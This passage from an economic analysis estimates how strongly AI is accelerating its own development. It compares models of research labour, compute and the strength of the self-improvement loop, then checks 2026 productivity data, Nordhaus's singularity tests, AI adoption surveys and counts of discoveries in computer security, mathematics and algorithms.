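where $L$ is labour, $E$ is research compute, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. Above 1 the two are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. At exactly 1 the formula becomes $R = L^{1/2}E^{1/2}$. With compute fixed at 1, research effort rises as follows:

| Labour | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
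|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

In the first column, a million AI researchers could at most double the research effort. The loop would stall almost at once, whatever $r$ was while companies were adding people and chips together.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ from how AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. Labour and compute came out as substitutes when they measured research compute by its raw amount, but as complements when they measured it by how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company could afford. The prices are also hard to measure, because staff take much of their pay in shares and some chips come through partnerships. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive,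 which seems right.

Much therefore depends on how big a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, doubling training efficiency lets them train twice as many of those models to a given level on the same chips. Effective research compute then grows along with AI labour, even if the company buys no more chips. If only near-frontier experiments are informative, greater efficiency doesn't let researchers run more of them, because each one still uses a fixed fraction of the compute in the largest training run.

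Cunningham and colleagues also reply that companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for others. A company short of chips, or an AI told to improve itself with a fixed supply of them, might find methods that make much better use of small runs, as university labs do to some extent today. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it at the frontier. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an earlier essay that predicts an intelligence explosion, accepts that limited compute for experiments is a plausible bottleneck but concludes that none of the bottlenecks it considers would definitively slow progress.

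Even the middle case requires a higher $r$. In the formula Tadepalli used, labour has an exponent of 0.55. If research compute stays fixed and experiments still need as much of it, $r$ has to exceed $1/0.55$, or about 1.8, for progress to keep accelerating. Only the most optimistic of Chan and colleagues' central estimates is above that.

AI companies could narrow this down fairly easily. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer an experiment that gives teams random amounts of labour and compute. Failing that, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

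### Training runs and unfinished automation

Training runs also limit how fast the loop can go. Chan and colleagues say they take three months or more, and the sixth doubling in the $r = 1.2$ case already takes only three months. A company can use some improvements without waiting for a new model, such as better tools or code that runs the old model more cheaply. But if the next gain depends on a smarter model, the company has to finish training that model first. More efficient training could shorten the run, but companies have so far preferred to use such savings to train a stronger model.

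AI may also speed up some parts of the research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". If training needs two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them, AI can at best halve the total computation. The spurt is then over until AI learns to improve the other process too. Some components also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

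One experiment found a plateau of this kind. METR measured how much spending on agents and on people sped up the training of NanoGPT, a small public language model. Based on interviews with contributors, it estimated that human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so its exact shape means little. But the pattern fits what many researchers report informally, that agents quickly find the easy improvements and then get stuck.

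Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* argues that running more copies doesn't solve this. More agents get through many problems sooner, but in the experiments it reviews, the benefit of adding agents shrinks very quickly on harder problems and may reach zero. In the model, that means a low $l$. If $b$ is 0.5 and running very many agents lowers $l$ from 0.6 to 0.3, $r$ falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that a company will get more repetition and friction as it adds agents and compute, and calls this loss.

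The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, disagrees. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI has recently become so good at, because a computer can check the results and persistence pays off. AI already works about ten times faster than people and can run around the clock, so he estimates that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week. (Ten times the speed for 168 hours instead of 40 gives 42 times as much.) His argument is strongest for work that a model can practise thousands of times. It is weaker for decisions such as what to put into a three-month training run, which give very few chances to practise.

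People still make such decisions. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could by default accelerate further. Both the plateau and the results of Naam's agent experiments reflect the models available at the time. The loop depends on whether the next model gets past the point where the last one stopped, and by how much.

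### A calculation of the loop's present strength

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists led by a researcher at METR, tried to put a number on the whole loop in September 2026. They ask when AI could accelerate progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds research effort, which improves the software again. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

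$$s = r \times x \times c$$

Here $x$ is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the capability index, and $c$ is the number of points gained by multiplying software efficiency by about 2.7 (an increase of 1 in its natural logarithm). If $s$ exceeds 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

They set $r$ at 1 because efficiency and effort had each roughly tripled every year. They put $c$ at 6.5, based on the relation between training compute and index scores. The threshold for $x$ is then $1/6.5$, or about 15% per index point. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 index points. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, the effort doubles, which is just enough to offset ideas becoming twice as hard to find.

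The actual value of $x$ is much harder to estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, the strength of the loop is about 0.56, a little over half of what is needed for research to keep speeding itself up.

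Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, and research needs compute too. Kwa notes that Anthropic itself put the overall gain in research and development "well short of" twofold. A gain below twofold would put $x$ under 4.5% and the loop under 0.3.

A higher $r$ could shift the result the other way. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, $r$ would be 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be past it. But threefold growth fits the index better. It accounts for about 7 of the 15 points gained each year since 2024, leaving 8 for larger training runs. Tenfold growth would account for all 15, which is possible only if training compute for the best models has hardly grown. Tenfold growth can't be ruled out, because good public data on training compute stops in 2024.

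The two-year average also hides a rise in $x$. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop appears to be getting stronger. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Two of the nine, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

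A self-sustaining loop might also improve only a narrow set of skills. In another of their models, AI keeps getting better at the skills that improve algorithms, such as optimising code against a clear target, while its other abilities advance at the old pace for lack of suitable data. Software efficiency would then improve faster and faster without AI becoming much better at anything else.

### What Anthropic's doubling adds

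METR's assessment of Anthropic came out seven weeks later. In this model, even a loop below its threshold can double the pace of software progress. If a company keeps adding people and chips at a steady rate, a loop of strength $s$ eventually makes software progress $1/(1-s)$ times as fast as it would otherwise be, and the pace then stays at that level. The pace doubles when $s$ is 0.5 and is 2.3 times as fast when $s$ is 0.56.

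But this takes time, and Anthropic's models sped up within about a year. Suppose software efficiency had been tripling each year and $b$ is 1. A loop with a strength of 0.56 that started from nothing would make software progress 1.6 times as fast after one year and twice as fast after two. Doubling the speed within a year would require a strength of 0.75, and tripling it would require a strength of 1. If Cotra's two- to threefold speed-up in software progress is right and AI did nearly all of it through this loop, the loop was already close to the threshold.

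It was probably weaker than that, because some of the extra effort came from computing power that Anthropic bought. Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron*, published in Hyperdimensional, mentions sceptics who observed that the company's capability growth seems to come from its spending on compute, which is growing even faster.

The staff polls don't show a stronger loop either, even though reported productivity rose from about 4 times in March to about 12 times in the autumn. Anthropic's own index would have risen by about 16 points in those seven months if it grew at the 27 to 29 points a year that dprkay found for the largest models. A threefold gain over 16 points is about 7% a point, slightly less than the earlier 9%. This doesn't prove that the loop weakened, because the polls used different questions and the two indexes may not share a scale. But it does show that much better models can produce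 a much larger uplift without each index point adding a larger percentage.

Together, METR's findings make it more likely than it seemed in September that the loop is well above half strength, but they don't show that its strength has passed 1. According to Zvi, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR examined experiments and training time.

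### Superintelligence within a year, or a loop ten times too weak

Cotra goes considerably further than METR. Her extrapolation runs roughly as follows:

1. AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, which takes a research uplift of perhaps ten.
2. The human workforce grows at about its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep growing merely to hold the doubled pace.
3. Better models will probably help more and more, which brings the next models sooner.
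4. If this compounds with nothing in the way, it leads to superintelligence within a year.

She calls the extrapolation naive. At the doubled pace, a year of progress at the old rate takes six months. If the next year's worth takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on, the total is twelve months, which is how such a date can come out.

Steps 2 and 3 have opposite effects, so growing help from AI could do no more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, leaving the pace at double the old rate. For each stretch of progress that used to take a year to take half as long as the one before, research effort would have to grow much faster than the difficulty. Training compute couldn't grow fast enough to match that pace, so almost all of the 15 index points would have to come from software, which means a tenfold gain in efficiency. With $r$ and $b$ both at 1, research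 effort would have to rise tenfold over those 15 points to offset the difficulty and another twofold to double the pace, or twentyfold in total. That is about 20% a point, more than twice the 9% from the staff survey.

Naam's estimate, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is at the low end. He calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which would put its strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. He argues that improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step, and that full automation wouldn't remove them. He also points to how little AI does alone. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and Anthropic's chart of who does its research shows no cases in which AI completed the work autonomously. He expects AI to improve itself without people at some point,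 but doubts that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

With Cunningham and colleagues' values for $r$ and $c$, the three positions compare like this:

| | Naam | Cunningham and colleagues | A one-year timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort gained per index point | 1.5% to 3% | 9% | About 20% |
| Strength of the loop | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| Eventual effect on software progress | 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast | 2.3 times as fast | Keeps accelerating |

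Everyone in the table accepts that returns diminish and that AI helps. They disagree about how much research effort each improvement in AI adds and whether that amount is rising. Naam's range corresponds to a total gain of only 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points since early 2025, while Cotra starts from ten times. Naam's figure isn't unreasonable, since OpenAI's staff implied about the same when they said what they would give up to keep their agents, and technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 reported 1.4 to 2 times.

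Naam wrote in September, before METR reported on Anthropic. A loop as weak as his would have made software progress at Anthropic 7% to 15% faster after a year. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3, but even that is hard to get from such a weak loop, unless METR is wrong about AI's share or most of the effect came from buying more compute. The one-year timetable is harder to reconcile with the other evidence, since no gain per index point measured so far is anywhere near 20%.

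The timetable can also be tested soon, because it requires Anthropic's models to be improving about four times as fast by May 2027 as they were before October 2025. If the company keeps training at full speed and the pace is still only double the earlier rate, the gains aren't compounding as the timetable requires.

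## Whether a break shows in science and the economy

A break in technological progress should eventually affect what is produced outside AI companies. It should raise labour productivity, or output per hour of work, and help scientists and engineers make discoveries sooner. By late 2026, American productivity was growing at an unremarkable rate. Public records of discoveries showed a sharp acceleration in computer security, a probable one in mathematics and none in algorithms.

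### Why productivity may rise late

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that factory owners took decades to get large gains from electricity because they had to redesign their factories first. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the 1990s, about forty years after businesses bought their first computers, and slowed again after the mid-2000s.

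Reorganising can even lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a firm takes 5 of its 100 staff off their usual work for two years to redesign how everyone else uses AI. Its output falls by about 5% while its hours stay the same. The redesign might later raise output by 20%, but someone who looked only at the first two years would conclude that AI had made the firm less productive.

### Nordhaus's tests

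The Yale economist William Nordhaus devised tests for signs of an approaching singularity in economic data, defining the singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20% a year. Nordhaus (2015) applied the tests to the United States in a working paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he later developed into a paper of the same title (Nordhaus, 2021).

In his main model, the economy uses labour and information capital, such as computers and software. The productivity of information capital, $B$, grows at a constant rate $h$. If labour and information capital are complements, labour becomes the bottleneck and better computers eventually stop mattering. If they are substitutes, information capital $K$ gradually takes over production, and output $Y$ approaches $cBK$, where $c$ is a constant. When people invest a fraction $s$ of output in more information capital,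 and none of it wears out, output grows at the rate

$$g = h + s\,\frac{Y}{K} = h + s\,c\,B_0\,e^{ht}$$

The growth rate then rises exponentially. If $h$ is 10% and investment initially adds another 10 percentage points, output grows 20% a year at the start, 37% after ten years and 84% after twenty. Reaching that stage takes a long time, though. In Nordhaus's simulation, which starts with labour still doing much of the work, growth takes about 70 years to exceed the range of his chart.

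The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. So steadily improving computers could cause an economic singularity without recursive self-improvement, as long as they can replace enough of what people do.

Nordhaus applied seven tests, one to consumers' spending and six to production:

| What he measured | What an approaching singularity would bring | What he found |
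|---|---|---|
| Consumers' spending | A rising share for the goods that get cheaper fastest | A slightly falling share |
| Productivity | Faster and faster growth | About 1.3% a year since 1949, drifting down |
| Capital's share of income | A rise towards 100% | A rise of almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | A faster and faster fall | A fall of 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% |
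| Capital per unit of output | A very rapid rise | A slow fall |
| Information capital's share of all capital | A rise towards 100% | Mostly a rise: software, research and other intellectual property went from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 |
| Wages after inflation | Faster and faster growth | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% |

Productivity in this table means output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it grows more slowly than output per hour.

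Only two of the seven tests were positive: capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. Nordhaus extended both trends and concluded that the singularity was about a century away or more. Extending a trend is a poor way to date an accelerating process, because the early part of the curve looks almost straight. The tests are more useful for checking whether an acceleration has started.

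### The same tests in 2026

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That figure is preliminary and covers only three months. Over the year to that quarter, output per hour rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The exchange operator CME Group lists gains of 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. These yearly figures show no upward trend since ChatGPT's release.

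Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. At the faster rate, output per hour doubles in about 32 years instead of 47. AI can't account for all of this improvement, because the period starts three years before ChatGPT's release.

Small changes in the trend are also hard to detect because the statistics keep changing. In early 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Together with growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

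Capital's share of income is still rising. Workers received 53.0% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gave a slightly lower figure for the previous quarter, presumably since revised.) Nordhaus counted everything except pay as capital's share, which makes it 47%. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches about 80%. At the 0.47 percentage points a year he used for his projection, that would take another 70 years, which is still close to the date of 2100 he gave eleven years ago.

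This test would be more convincing if economists knew why capital's share was rising. The rise began long before language models, and Nordhaus mentions that some analysts attribute much of it to housing or measurement errors.

Wage growth has not accelerated. Hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, about the same as the 1.1% a year that Nordhaus found for 2000 to 2013, though he used a different price index. The data centres that AI companies are building should raise information capital's share of all capital, so the investment test will probably stay positive. But that share measures what companies buy, so it would rise during a construction boom even if the data centres never made the rest of the economy grow faster.

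Official statistics may miss some of AI's benefits because they value a free product at nothing. Nordhaus estimated that the free internet had added about $135 billion in value by 2015, which meant that official statistics had underestimated productivity growth by 0.04 percentage points a year. His stated assumptions give about $400 billion, but that would still raise the error only to about 0.1 points a year. When people use a free chatbot at work, the statistics already include any extra output their employer sells.

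### How many firms use AI, and what they get from it

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses on whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share saying yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that most of this rise probably came from a change in the question. Until November 2025, the bureau asked about using AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about using AI in "any of its business functions", which also covers a firm that uses AI only for marketing or accounts.

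The survey question has stayed the same since the change, and AI use has grown quickly. By early October 2026, 40.7% of the largest firms were using AI, up about ten percentage points from February. The rate was 33.5% among firms with 100 to 249 employees and between 21% and 24% in every size group below 50 employees.

The bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new wording might explain any sudden change in the rate in the first results after that date.

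Other surveys find much wider use but little effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years.

One reason may be that the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if it doubled their productivity during that time, they would gain 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. They expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. That gain would matter to economists, but it is far from a singularity. The survey predates most of the 2026 models.

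Firms can adopt AI without changing how they work. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small businesses that had taken part in its training programme. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who have taken a business course aren't typical, so the gap between 86% and 15% is more informative than either figure alone.

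Software firms should find it easiest to turn AI into output, because language models are best at writing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%. If both figures describe the same programmers, 2.8 times the coding brought 1.3 times the releases, which matches the earlier formula for research output, $C^{a}R^{1-a}$, if coding makes up about a quarter of the work on a release. People still have to decide what to build, test it and agree that it is ready. However, releases vary in size, so a 30% rise in their number could mean more or less than 30% more software.

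### Counting discoveries

A break could show in discoveries sooner than in productivity, because researchers can use a new model the day it comes out. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a change of pace around January 2026 in public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. They counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI. This avoids disputes over credit, but a faster pace could have causes other than AI. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush expect that some mistakes remain.

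#### Computer security

The change is clearest in reports of security flaws. The table scales the 2026 counts to a full year:

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data over networks) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
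| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The US national database, which covers all kinds of software, had as many entries by early August as in the whole of 2025.

The records don't prove that AI caused the rise, though it is the obvious explanation. Without the reports that credit AI, the rate for Firefox would still have risen nearly 2.5 times. Some finders may have used AI without saying so, and others may have searched harder by ordinary methods because they feared what attackers could do with AI. Companies have also spent heavily on the search. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $100 million worth of use of Claude Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws.

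An increase in reported security flaws doesn't mean an equal increase in danger or in the value of the findings. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more published flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers had used. This gap may narrow, because attacks often come months after publication. Serious flaws also generally increased more slowly than minor ones.

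#### Mathematics

The number of new mathematics papers has risen sharply. Researchers posted 743 papers in combinatorics to the main preprint server in July 2026, twice the monthly average for 2025. But AI makes it easier to write papers as well as to prove theorems, so METR also checked lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance.

Most of those lists have too few problems or too few solutions to show a change. The best one for this purpose is a collection of 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green, who last revised it in December 2025. Mathematicians solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. METR counts three more solutions in roughly the next eight months, two of them with AI, though one of these answers only half of a problem. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, there would be about a one-in-eight chance of three or more in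 that time, so this is weak evidence of an acceleration.

Paul Erdős left many mathematical problems, and the number solved each year appears to rise in 2024 and again in 2026, when AI began to solve many of them. But METR dated each solution by the year of a cited paper, which the mathematician who maintains the list warns against. Nobody has explained the 2024 rise.

The individual results are more impressive than the counts, though mathematicians can check some of them much more easily than others:

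- *The Jacobian conjecture.* This conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials. It states that if a certain determinant is a constant other than zero, another polynomial function can undo the first. A mathematician named Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. To check it, a mathematician can compute the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output.
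- *A non-sofic group.* Groups are the structures that mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and a group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it. OpenAI's Astra constructed one that isn't, which answers half of Green's Problem 100. Checking this requires a proof that no approximation exists, which is harder than checking a single example.
- *Green's Problem 44.* Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled this question about sieves, which are methods of removing numbers from a list by their remainders.

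METR treats all three as solved. When it published the study in August, Green hadn't yet marked either of his problems as solved, but he may not have updated the list.

Anthropic also reported a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. An employee who isn't a mathematician had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. The hypothesis itself was still open in METR's August count. That month, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would settle at least a million conjectures by the end of the year. To reach a million from the 1,000 a month he thought likely, the monthly total would have to grow more than fivefold every month.

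#### Algorithms

Better algorithms matter most for recursive self-improvement, and METR found no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress. It tracked seven measures, including the speed of training small neural networks, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of software that solves planning problems. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 from better software alone, with no sign of a faster pace in 2026.

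AI has contributed to two of the seven. In a contest to train an image-recognition network as quickly as possible, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, a improvement of ordinary size for that contest. In a similar contest that uses NanoGPT, five improvements are credited to AI. By one estimate, the time needed to train a model to about GPT-2's level fell roughly 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but those five improvements made up only a small part of this. Progress in the NanoGPT contest has been steadier since September 2025, possibly because contestants use AI without mentioning it.

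In January 2026, researchers reported that a simple model had beaten the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. METR finds this puzzling because, if improvements are that cheap, they should have become common.

One possible reason is that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process that made text generation more than 15% more efficient, but none of METR's seven measures would register that gain. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Claude Fable 5 model will help with building frontier models, so outsiders trying to improve training code may have weaker AI help than Anthropic's staff. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for Stockfish, because anyone can read and improve its code. People may have spent less on AI for Stockfish, or the remaining improvements may be harder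 for AI to find.

### Fast research in a slow economy

AI research could speed up enormously inside a few companies without visibly affecting national statistics. If AI research makes up 0.1% of a country's output and doubles in a year, national output rises by 0.1%, which is smaller than an ordinary revision to the productivity figures. The larger effects would come later, when other businesses used the resulting models, and those businesses would first have to reorganise slowly, as with any other technology. So ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is almost no evidence against a feedback loop at Anthropic or OpenAI.

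People who see AI as a normal technology reasonably reply that electricity changed history because of how factories and households used it, and that better generators alone would not have been a break in technological progress. Supporters of AI have promised new medicines, rapid science and great wealth. If models mostly get better at building models while output per hour grows about 2% a year, the promised break hasn't happened yet.

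That is a fair description of the economy in 2026, but it leaves open whether AI is speeding up its own development. The security records are also some evidence against the view that all of AI's effects outside the laboratory will take decades. Within months, thousands more flaws came to light in everyday software, and AI found at least some of them. Anyone with a capable model can search public code for flaws without a company having to reorganise. Fixing a flaw still depends on the software's maintainers, and then on users installing the update.
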